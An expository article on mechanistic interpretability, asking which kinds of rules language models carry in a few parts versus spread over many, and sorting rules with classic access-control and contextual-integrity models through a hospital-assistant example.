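# Which kinds of rules language models represent locally and which stay distributed

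## Rules, networks and what "local" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text follows rules, where a rule is any condition on what the model may or must output. The model learns some rules in training, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and gets others from instructions that a company or user puts in the prompt.

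A publisher might instruct a model never to print a certain person's name. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether an output breaks this rule, because the answer depends on one string of letters. A hospital might instruct a model to tell a patient's test results only to that patient's own doctor. The same sentence about the same blood test follows this rule when one doctor asks and breaks it when another does, so the answer depends on how the person asking, the patient and the results are related.

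Researchers call a mechanism local when few parts of the network carry it and distributed when many do. One hypothesis is that a rule tied to a particular word is local, while a rule about relations, or about the form of a text, is distributed. The difference matters because a rule carried by three parts is easier to monitor, and perhaps to edit, than one carried by three thousand. Whether a rule counts as local also depends on which parts are counted, so researchers who count different parts can reach opposite answers about the same model.

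### The parts of a transformer

Current language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both kinds of component read the vector, compute something and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe the running total, which the field calls the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

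r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention heads and m(i) the output of the MLP. Because the contributions only add up, a researcher can take the final vector apart into what each component put there.

Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions up to that point and copies in a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, the MLP neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a more probable next token. When a model obeys a ban on a name, this shows up in the output as a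 low logit on the name's first token where the name would otherwise come next.

### Five senses of "local"

A unit is a single number in one of these lists, either a coordinate of the residual stream or an MLP neuron. A direction is a line through the space of all possible vectors, and we read it by taking a weighted sum of many units. For each sense of "local", the table gives an invented finding about the banned name.

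| Local in | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|
| Units | Resetting three MLP neurons lets the name through |
| Directions | Removing one direction lets the name through, though hundreds of units make it up |
| Heads | Two heads bring the ban from the instruction to the place where the name would appear |
| Layers | The name's logit drops between layers 20 and 22 and hardly moves elsewhere |
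| Token positions | Only the position just before the name matters |

A rule can easily be local in one of these senses but not in another. For example, Pythia-410M, a small open model, has a residual stream of 1,024 units. Suppose that its layer 12 MLP marks "the banned name is about to come" by adding a vector of length 10 along a direction v, and that v has an entry of ±0.05 on 400 of the units and zero on the other 624, which gives it length one (400 × 0.05² = 1). Suppose also that the rest of the network's activity makes each unit fluctuate independently, with a standard deviation of 1.

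When the mark is present, each of the 400 units shifts by 0.5, half of its ordinary fluctuation. A guess about whether the mark is present based on one unit is right about 60 per cent of the time. The weighted sum along v shifts by 10 against a fluctuation of 1, so a guess based on the sum, with a cut-off at 5, is wrong only about three times in ten million. Resetting one unit to its usual value lowers the average sum from 10 to 9.975, while removing v lowers it to zero. The mark is therefore local to one direction and one layer but distributed over 400 units, and it would be correct to report both that a single direction controls the ban and that no single neuron does.

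Superposition is a leading explanation for why a network would spread one mark over 400 units. On this account, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 1,024 dimensions can hold only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03, so a feature of strength 10 changes the reading of another by about 0.3, which is harmless. With a hundred such features active at once, the interference adds up to around 3, and a cut-off at 5 starts to produce errors. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at a time. It would also explain polysemanticity, in which single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues insist that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models,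 and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Attention heads have a similar problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. The pieces from the attention layers had recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous token, but they typically spanned several heads. A finding that "four heads carry the rule" may therefore describe one computation that spans four heads, or four separate computations.

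### Four methods

To probe a model, a researcher runs it on labelled text, stores the vectors from some layer, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new text, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model may not use it. It can also be unclear what the probe is detecting. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Because categories correlate with particular words, the probe may be predicting the category by recognising the words. This is an especially serious problem when comparing rules tied to particular words with structural rules.

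In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and check how the model's behaviour changes. They may set a unit or head to zero or to its average value, or remove the part of each vector that lies along a chosen direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the last method on a behaviour it calls derailing. The experimenters fitted a direction at layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one. Derailments fell from 21 of 50 prompts to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the experimenters swapped the prompts used for fitting and testing. A drop like this shows that the behaviour relied on the direction. The absence of a drop shows much less, since other components may do the same work. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), removing any single head left accuracy on one task unchanged at 0.95 because the heads were interchangeable.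 A large drop can also mislead, because some heads affect far more than the rule being tested. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a handful of "universal" heads that would look important for any rule, since removing them damages nearly every task and often leaves the model repeating itself.

Activation patching compares two runs of a model on different prompts. For the hospital rule, one prompt might have the patient's own doctor asking, and the other a different doctor. The researcher copies the activations of one component from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment can't detect anything the prompts share, so what it can find depends on the choice of pair. Patching also takes a separate pass through the network for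 every component, so large studies use faster approximations based on gradients (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

Sparse autoencoders look for directions without any labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small extra network to rebuild each activation vector x from a dictionary of directions f₁, f₂, and so on:

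x̂ = Σ cⱼ fⱼ, with c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The autoencoder computes its coefficients c with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty α‖c‖₁, which pushes most of the coefficients to zero, so that only a few features describe each vector. One of the resulting features responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of a following "s". Two other features also responded to apostrophes, but in words like "we'll" and "don't". Whether the apostrophe is one feature or three depends on the dictionary, which can change between training runs. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of the features recur after retraining with a different random seed. An autoencoder is good for suggesting candidate features, but to show that one matters, a researcher still has to remove it, switch it on alone, and check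 that the effect stays confined to the concept.

### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and it is used if altering it changes the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show that decodable information can go largely unused. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Probes could read how deep the nesting was at each point, and how far apart brackets stood in the nesting structure. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions barely reduced it. But blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its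 partner, lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Patching gave consistent results, since restoring activations just before the second layer's attention repaired nothing, while restoring them just after it repaired everything.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights, they found that depth and distance both help steer attention to the right bracket. The residual-stream result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the behaviour does not need those particular directions. A two-layer network with one head per layer also has few places to distribute a computation.

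Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer positions changed the model's count even though probes found little number information there. In the last layer, probes read the count well from positions that no longer affected the answer. Probes can therefore miss positions where a rule operates and point to positions where it doesn't, so a claim that a rule is local needs evidence that the model uses the information there.

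### Counting what has to go

A single yardstick helps in comparing experiments that count different things. Let M be a score for keeping the rule, such as the share of test prompts on which the model complies. Write M_full for the intact model, M_S for the model after removal of a set S of parts, and M_0 for the score it would get with no rule in force. The share of the behaviour lost is

(M_full − M_S) / (M_full − M_0)

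and the removal count N(q) is the size of the smallest set whose joint removal loses at least the share q. This adapts the necessity score that Barez and colleagues propose, which compares M_S with M_full alone. Subtracting M_0 matters for prohibitions, because a model with no reason to mention the banned name will comply nearly always, ban or no ban.

The word "joint" also matters because removing parts one at a time finds nothing when the network has copies. *The Kinetics of Training* therefore counts the smallest group of heads whose removal together destroys an ability. That number rose from one or two in small or early models to three in large or late ones. Big networks have too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers rank the parts by estimated importance and remove them from the top. A published count is therefore an upper bound on N(q).

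Whether a behaviour counts as local can depend on the threshold q. In the *From Behavior to Mechanism* experiment, one direction accounted for 57 per cent of the derailments on one half of the prompts and 78 per cent on the other. The behaviour is therefore local at q = 0.5, with a removal count of one direction, but at q = 0.8 that direction is not enough. In the invented example of a mark on 400 units, if compliance rises in proportion to the reading along v, then N(0.1) is 40 units and N(0.9) is 360. If a later layer reacts only when the reading passes 5, N(0.1) is about 160 and N(0.9) about 235. The mark is stored identically in both cases, but the rest of the network responds to it differently, and a count at one threshold does not separate the effect of storage from the effect of that response.

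Any network also gets worse when it loses enough parts, whichever they are, so a count of the units behind a rule needs a control that removes the same number at random. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 0.5 per cent of units most responsive to grammar lowered performance on a standard grammar test by 5.34 per cent on average, against 0.97 per cent for random units. Removing the top 5 per cent lowered it by 15.17 per cent, against 12.72 per cent for random units. The larger removal is much weaker evidence about grammar because removing random units does nearly as much damage.

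How local a rule looks also depends on which parts of the model are counted. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to account almost fully for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they counted coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons, the circuits (sets of parts that together produce a behaviour) were about a hundred times larger. Li and Subramani made a broader comparison across six tasks and five models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with single MLP neurons. They took the top 10 per cent of parts for each example and defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples.

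| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When a model is divided into coarse parts, all examples of a task appear to use the same parts, but so does every other task. Dividing it more finely reveals parts that are specific to the task, though hardly any of them recur from one example to the next. Both columns come from one gradient method. A second method gave the same contrast but picked out quite different parts. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical.

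*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that smaller decisions also affect the results, with faithfulness scores changing greatly after reasonable-looking changes to how the experimenter ablates. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, partly addresses this by measuring how well circuits of many sizes reproduce the model's behaviour and taking the area under the curve, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single cut-off. A similar remedy for N(q) is to report it at several values of q, along with the kind of part, the method of removal and the random control.

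### An older debate

The terms "local" and "distributed" predate language models by decades. In a 1986 chapter titled "Distributed Representations", Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted networks that use one unit for each thing with networks that represent each thing as a pattern over many units, where each unit takes part in many patterns. Localist codes are easy to read, but distributed codes make better use of a limited number of units and degrade gradually when some of them fail. The contrast became part of a wider debate over whether language and thought depend on discrete symbols or continuous quantities.

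Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models combine symbolic and continuous processing. This is possible because the nonlinear functions inside a network can respond gradually over part of their range and almost like a switch elsewhere. Training determines what the network uses each mode for. Boleda cites two examples of the switch-like mode: a translation model in which changing one neuron turned a French verb from past to present tense, and an attention head in the model BERT that links "its" to the noun it belongs with, several words further on. In the small model GPT-2, about 90 per cent of heads do several unrelated jobs and about 10 per cent do only one, although nothing required this specialisation.

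This is limited evidence of locality, because Boleda calls processing near-discrete when some small part of the network has an interpretable causal role, and explicitly allows that other parts may be involved too. In one of the cited cases, researchers removed the heads that fill in the right name in sentences like "John gave a drink to …", and backup heads took over some of the work. A behaviour can therefore be near-discrete and still have a high removal count.

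*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether single units carry meaning. The study matched individual residual stream units in 12 models with units of other models, human brain responses and linguistic features, then rotated the axes at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves all the geometry but scrambles the units, so it should make no difference if the units are arbitrary. The rotation had a small but very consistent effect. Between models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in every pair. In most comparisons, the best rotation found matched much better than the original units. Units in the residual stream therefore carry some meaning of their own, but most of the structure lies along directions that span multiple units.

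Boleda's survey fits poorly with the hypothesis about word-tied rules, because its near-discrete examples come overwhelmingly from grammar and its standard example of a distributed representation is word meaning. But a word's meaning is different from its identity, and a ban on a name concerns only the string. Some details in the survey also lean towards the hypothesis. For example, one study found far fewer neurons responding to determiners and numerals, which form short lists, than to nouns and verbs. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) is more directly relevant. It examines a transformer with an unusual, purpose-built type of block. In that model, single units represented features of individual tokens even in the deep layers, while operations on abstract structure across tokens took 15 to 40 units each, and no single unit reproduced them.

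## Sorting rules by what must be known to apply them

Testing the hypothesis requires sorting rules without reference to the network. If researchers called a rule simple because they had found it in three neurons, the claim that simple rules are local would be true by definition. Computer security provides an independent scheme, because each of its formal models of who may do what specifies which facts a program must check before allowing or refusing an action. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace sixty years of these models and find that each generation added a dimension of control that its successors kept.

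An invented hospital assistant, built on a language model, can serve as an example for all of them. Staff, patients and visitors type questions to it, and it can open files, including files on drug trials that outside companies sponsor. The hospital gives it six rules:

1. Never print a certain name.
2. Answer in JSON (a data format made of labelled fields inside nested brackets), in under 50 words.
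3. Only clinicians see lab results.
4. A clinician sees only their own patients' results.
5. After opening one sponsor's file, do not open a rival's.
6. Replies to visitors must not depend on the diagnosis.

### Entries, labels, roles and attributes

The first generation of models centres on a table called the access matrix. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) gives it a row for every domain (a context with its own powers, such as a user's account) and a column for every protected object. Each cell holds a set of rights, such as "read" or "write". Each rule is therefore a triple of subject, object and right, and a checker applies it by looking up one cell. Rule 1 fits this model if the name is the object and printing is the right. No row contains that right, so the check depends only on whether the name is present, not on who is asking.

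A matrix needs an entry for every combination of subject and object, which becomes unwieldy in a large organisation, and labels avoid this. In Bell–LaPadula, a 1970s model that reflects military practice, every object has a classification, such as "secret", and a set of categories. Every subject has a clearance and a list of the categories they need to know about. Brewer and Nash restate the model's two main conditions in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. A subject may read an object only if their clearance is high enough and their list includes all the object's categories. They may write to an object only if its label is at least as restrictive as the labels of the objects they are drawing on. The second condition stops a person with clearance from copying a secret into a public file.

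Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalises this. The model has a set of security classes, a relation → between classes that may pass information to one another, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of a result computed from several sources. A value computed from a₁, …, aₙ may go into b only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

Under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and the classes are the eight possible subsets of those three categories. If the hospital assistant writes a reply from a lab result and a bill, the reply belongs to the class {medical, financial}. It may go to someone whose class includes both categories, but not to an accounts clerk whose class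 is only {financial}. The checker determines this by comparing the labels.

Labels can express rule 3 if the hospital marks lab results as medical and clears clinicians for medical information. Roles express it more directly. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed roles as a better fit for civilian organisations than letting individual users set permissions. A role is a collection of permissions, and users receive permissions only through their roles, according to a history of the model by NIST, the US standards institute. When a new doctor arrives, the hospital assigns them the role "clinician" without changing the role's permissions.

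Attributes are more general than identities or roles. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines a method that evaluates a policy over attributes of the subject and object, and conditions such as the time or the user's location. One example policy lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view heart patients' records. The guide describes the older methods as special cases in some ways, since an access list uses the attribute of identity and a role-based system uses the attribute of role.

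A checker for rule 3 needs one fact about the person asking and one about the content of the reply, whichever of the three models the hospital picks. It can establish each fact independently.

### Pairs, the past and comparisons

Rule 4 is different. Suppose the hospital has 40 clinicians and 2,000 patients, and each clinician treats 50 patients whom no one else treats. The rule then allows 2,000 of the 80,000 possible pairs of clinician and patient, or one in 40. If a checker knows only that Dr Osei is asking, the chance that a randomly chosen patient is hers is still one in 40, because she treats 50 of the 2,000. If it knows only that the results belong to Ms Varga, the chance that a randomly chosen clinician treats her is also one in 40. Neither fact alone changes the odds, but together they determine whether the rule allows the request.

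Security engineers met this problem in hospitals. NIST quotes a 2008 objection that a doctor who wants to see a patient's chart needs to be that patient's attending doctor, which a plain "doctor" role does not capture. NIST answers that the 1992 model grants access "only if" the role requirements are met, so the role is necessary but need not be sufficient, and designers can add a condition about the patient. Relationship-based access control builds that condition in. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an approach that bases policies on the relationship between the requester and the person concerned, instead of on roles or attributes.

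Applying rule 5 requires knowing not only the pair but also what the user has already opened. Brewer and Nash modelled the code of practice for market analysts, who must not advise one company while holding inside knowledge of a competitor. They group competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Someone who has opened a file may open other files on the same company, or files from a different conflict class, but nothing on a competitor. To track this, the system keeps a second matrix, N, with a true or false entry for whether each user has already opened each object.

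Suppose that sponsors A and B sell competing heart drugs and sponsor C sells vaccines. A researcher who starts with A's file may go on to C's but not to B's. If she had started with B's file, the assistant would have to refuse A's. The same request from the same researcher for the same file can therefore get opposite verdicts, depending on which files she has already opened. The policy also has to prevent indirect leaks. If she copies findings from A's file into C's, a colleague working on B can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore bar a user from writing to one company's files while able to read another company's undisguised information.

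Rule 6 concerns information flow, and no single reply can show whether the assistant has kept it. Denning explains why with the one-line program `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts at a nonzero value. After the program has run, anyone who can see b knows whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Similarly, a hospital assistant might leave out the ward number whenever a patient has an infectious disease. The reply would contain no medical word, but a visitor who knew the habit could infer from the missing number that the patient was infectious.

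To detect this, a checker has to compare two runs that differ only in the diagnosis and see whether the replies differ. The formal version of the requirement that they not differ is called noninterference. The checker need not run the program twice. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure that can prove from a program's text that its public results do not depend on confidential input, and the procedure was simple enough to build into most compilers of its day.

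Labels can enforce rule 6 more crudely. If the diagnosis is in the prompt, every reply is computed partly from medical information, so under Denning's condition it gets a medical label and can't be shown to visitors, even if it only says "visiting ends at eight". Rule 6 itself allows this reply if the assistant would have given it under any other diagnosis.

### Contextual integrity

A theory of privacy from outside computer science combines several of these classes. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, judges privacy by whether information moves according to the norms of a particular setting, such as medicine or friendship. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains the two kinds of norm in the theory's original form. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about symptoms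 but not about an investment portfolio. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. The doctor may share those symptoms with a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but should leave out the patient's name.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a norm with five parameters: the subject whom the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. The article gives the example of a US health privacy rule that lets a provider disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only with the prior approval of the patient's psychiatrist. The patient is both subject and recipient, the provider is the sender, psychotherapy notes are the type, and prior approval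 is the transmission principle.

This one rule draws on most of the security classes. "Psychotherapy notes" is an attribute of the content, "the patient's psychiatrist" is a relationship, and "prior approval" refers to the past. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of the theory in formal logic and similarly finds that privacy norms depend more than role-based control does on whom information is about, how it is transmitted, and what happened before or must happen afterwards. Contextual integrity is therefore better understood as a checklist of facts that may matter than as another class in the series.

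Formal versions of the theory turn the checklist into a test. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li et al., 2025) treats each transmission principle as a function p of the other four parameters. A flow complies if, for every combination of subject, sender, recipient and type in it, at least one principle p returns "true". The verdict therefore depends on all four parameters together, and applying a principle may also require further facts. Because one loose principle is enough to permit a flow, a prohibition works only if no principle on the list permits what it forbids.

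Nissenbaum insists that a complete norm needs values for all five parameters, and cites surveys in which people interpreted descriptions differently when some were missing. An experiment on rule 4 would have the same ambiguity if the prompt omitted, for example, whether the patient had consented. Nissenbaum accepts that designers can safely fix some of the parameters in a closed setting such as a hospital system. Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has argued for adding a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum finds this increasingly persuasive.

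### The hypothesis and its predictions

The hypothesis can now be stated in terms of the removal count N(q), the number of parts that must go before a share q of the behaviour is lost:

*For rules that a model keeps equally well, and with the same kind of part, method of removal and threshold q, N(q) is smaller for a token-keyed rule than for a structural or relational one.*

A ban on a name could work by lowering a single logit at the output. The network has no comparable built-in quantity for "this doctor treats this patient", so it has to find both people in the text, bring together the information about them and compare it. Each of these steps could involve different parts of the network. The table extends this reasoning to all six rules.

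| Rule | Security class | What a checker must read | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never print the name | Access matrix | One token, or the few tokens that spell the name | Local: a few units or one direction, acting just before the name |
| JSON, under 50 words | None | A count of words and the brackets still open | More distributed than the name ban |
| Only clinicians see lab results | Labels, roles or attributes | An attribute of the asker and one of the content | Between the name ban and the rule about own patients |
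| Own patients only | Relationships | A pair: this clinician and this patient | Distributed over heads and layers |
| No rival sponsor's file | History | The past: which files the user has opened | Distributed, and over many token positions too |
| Visitors' replies independent of diagnosis | Information flow | A comparison of two runs | The most distributed, if it has a location at all |

The hypothesis covers only the contrast between the name ban and the structural and relational rules. The order of the other rows is a guess based on how much a checker has to read, and evidence against that order would not refute the hypothesis. A relational rule that depended on as few parts as a well-matched word ban would be direct evidence against the hypothesis.

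Rule 6 may not have a removal count. A model can follow the rule simply because nothing carries the diagnosis into its replies to visitors. In that case no part of the model enforces the rule, and the model scores equally well with or without it, so the share of behaviour lost has a denominator of zero. It makes sense to ask where rule 6 is stored only if the model would leak the diagnosis without the rule.

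Parts of the model that serve many tasks could also bias the comparison. If removing a part leaves the model unable to recognise doctors, it will break rule 4, but it will break rule 3 as well. Counting such parts would make relational rules look distributed only because they use more of the model's general reading ability. A fair count includes a part only if removing it harms the rule clearly more than it harms comparable tasks.

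### Where the scheme falls short

Security models were built to control access, so they don't cover length, layout or grammar. Structural rules therefore need a second axis, based on what a writer must keep track of while producing the text. A ban on a single word is at one end because it requires no memory of the text so far. A length limit requires a running count, and JSON requires a record of which brackets are open and in what order. Grammatical agreement requires a link between two words that may be far apart. A rule has a place on both axes. For example, "give clinicians their own patients' results as JSON" is relational on the first and involves nesting on the second.

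Structural rules can also involve pairs, as when a verb has to match its subject or a closing bracket its opening one. These rules may need only one connection if the two items are easy to find, so they aren't necessarily as distributed as rule 4. The tiny networks that Sharma and colleagues trained on brackets, for example, relied heavily on a single attention link.

A checker and a language model also face different tasks. A checker can count the words in a finished answer, whereas the model has to choose each token before the answer exists, and must start closing its brackets in time to stay under 50 words. A checker also receives reliable facts. In one system Lampson describes, the operating system attaches the sender's identity to each message, so a program cannot forge it. Without a similar guarantee, the hospital assistant may have only the typed sentence "I am Dr Osei" to rely on.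 Wei and Xiong point out that outsiders can write into the text an AI agent uses to make such decisions. The model may therefore have to infer, perhaps using many of its parts, an attribute that a security program simply looks up.

Sorting is also difficult because people can restate a rule in a way that moves it to another class. The hospital could replace rule 4 with a list of the 2,000 permitted pairs, which turns a relationship into entries in an access matrix. It could also create a role for each patient's clinician, but Hu and colleagues warn that such narrow roles multiply until they become hard to manage, a problem known as role explosion. Attribute-based policies can also be relational for the purposes of the hypothesis. For example, the verdict of a policy that requires the asker's department to match the record's department depends on a pair.

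Such translations can lose part of the rule. Brewer and Nash tried to express their policy with Bell–LaPadula labels for nine companies in three conflict classes. Each user may see one company from each class, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 permitted combinations, and an administrator assigns each user one combination in advance. This prevents conflicts but removes the user's free choice. The labels also do not show what a user has already opened, which matters when someone has to take over a sick colleague's file. Brewer and Nash concluded that labels could express either the free choice or the prohibition but not both. Sandhu (1992) responded in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* by treating the same policy with a lattice of labels. Whether a rule belongs irreducibly to the history class therefore depends partly on how much a label may contain and when it may change.

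A language model trained on the list version of rule 4, with the hospital's 2,000 permitted pairs, might memorise the pairs, or it might learn to look up the attending clinician in the record and compare names. Both methods give the same answers for those patients, but probably use different parts of the network. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the model on a patient who was not in the training data, because a memorised list has no entry for that patient. Without this test, they could mistake 2,000 associations between names for a relational rule.

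Many practical rules also mix classes. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) uses seven policies for a university homework system. One of them lets a student review homework only if it has been submitted but not graded, the student is neither its author nor a previous reviewer, and it has fewer than three reviews. This rule combines two attributes, a relationship, a fact about the past and a count. After fine-tuning on synthetic examples, Mistral 7B, a small open model, decided 98.5 per cent of cases correctly. A checker limited to attributes scored 58.5 per cent, and one limited to roles scored 14.5 per cent. The only possible decisions were "allow" and "deny", so always giving the more common answer would score at least 50 per cent. The role checker's result therefore reflects how the study set it up at least as much as any limit of roles. The model's high score shows that a network can learn a mixed rule,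 but not whether it represents the five conditions separately or merges them.

The most basic limit of these classes is that they describe what decides a case, which need not match how a system stores the rule. Lampson's matrix shows this without a neural network. Most of its cells are empty, so real systems do not store the whole table. They may keep one global list of triples, a list for each user of the objects they can reach, or a list for each object of the users who can reach it. All three layouts produce the same verdicts. But if the hospital wants to withdraw Dr Osei's access to her 50 patients, it has to delete one list if lists are kept by user and edit 50 if they are kept by object. To withdraw everyone's access to Ms Varga's results, it would have to search all the users' lists in the first case but could delete a single list in the second. The number of parts that must change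 depends on the layout and on the change, even though the rule and its security class stay the same.

A trained network may use none of these layouts, and different stages of one rule may be local to different degrees. For rule 4, the model might use many heads to work out who is asking and whose results are at stake, and write the verdict "refuse" along a single direction that later layers read. N(q) would then be one if we count directions, as small as for any banned word, but perhaps dozens if we count heads.

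## The smallest mechanism each kind of rule needs

The case for the hypothesis depends on how large a mechanism each kind of rule needs. Researchers have partly worked this out for transformers, either by building a very small network that performs a task or by proving that no network below a certain size can perform it.

### From one logit to one attention head

A ban on a single token needs almost nothing. A model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Subtracting 5 from one logit therefore divides that token's odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the banned name had a probability of 0.5, its odds were 1 to 1, and the penalty leaves

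p = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.007

The whole mechanism is one number applied to one output, but the same penalty does less when the model is nearly certain. A name with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.40, and it takes a penalty of 10 to push it below 0.005. Small probabilities also add up over a long text. If the name would have had a probability of 0.5 in a hundred places, a model that samples its words will still print it at least once about half the time under the original penalty.

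A rule of the form "after A, say B" needs no layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. In these networks, each token's vector also passes directly from input to output, and this direct path can only link a token to the one right after it, as in "Barack Obama". A rule that also depends on an earlier token needs one attention head, which attends from the current token to the earlier one and raises the logit of a particular next token. In one of the paper's examples, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" at the current position raise the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

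However, a single head can't handle every three-word rule of the form "A … B C". How strongly it attends to A depends on A and B, and how much it then promotes C depends on A and C, so its effect has the form f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C). A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in one-layer models. A second head would fix this one, since each head could then handle one phrase.

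MLP layers can also hold rules about words. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer, without its bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The layer compares the incoming vector x with each row of K, called a key. The better the match, the more strongly the layer adds the corresponding row of V, called the value. A key and its value make up one neuron. A name ban could in principle be a single neuron whose key matches contexts where the name would otherwise come next and whose value lowers the name's logit.

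Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model by sampling 160 keys and asking annotators to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television, while those in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, and some were tied to a single word, such as "substitutes" at the end of the text. But a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68 per cent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory. When a memory did agree with the layer, the predicted word was a very common one, such as "the", 60 per cent of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may cache very common patterns, which are unlikely to include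 a patient's surname.

### Looking things up in the text

Suppose a text contains "Ms Varga" and later another "Ms". A model can predict "Varga" using two attention heads in successive layers. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Varga" now contains the information that "Ms" came before it. At the later "Ms", the second head uses this information to attend to "Varga" and raise its logit. Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head.

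*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads as ones that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise its logit. The mechanism is small, but it works for any pair of tokens.

The evidence that models rely on induction heads is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance, so other parts of the model must have contributed to its predictions.

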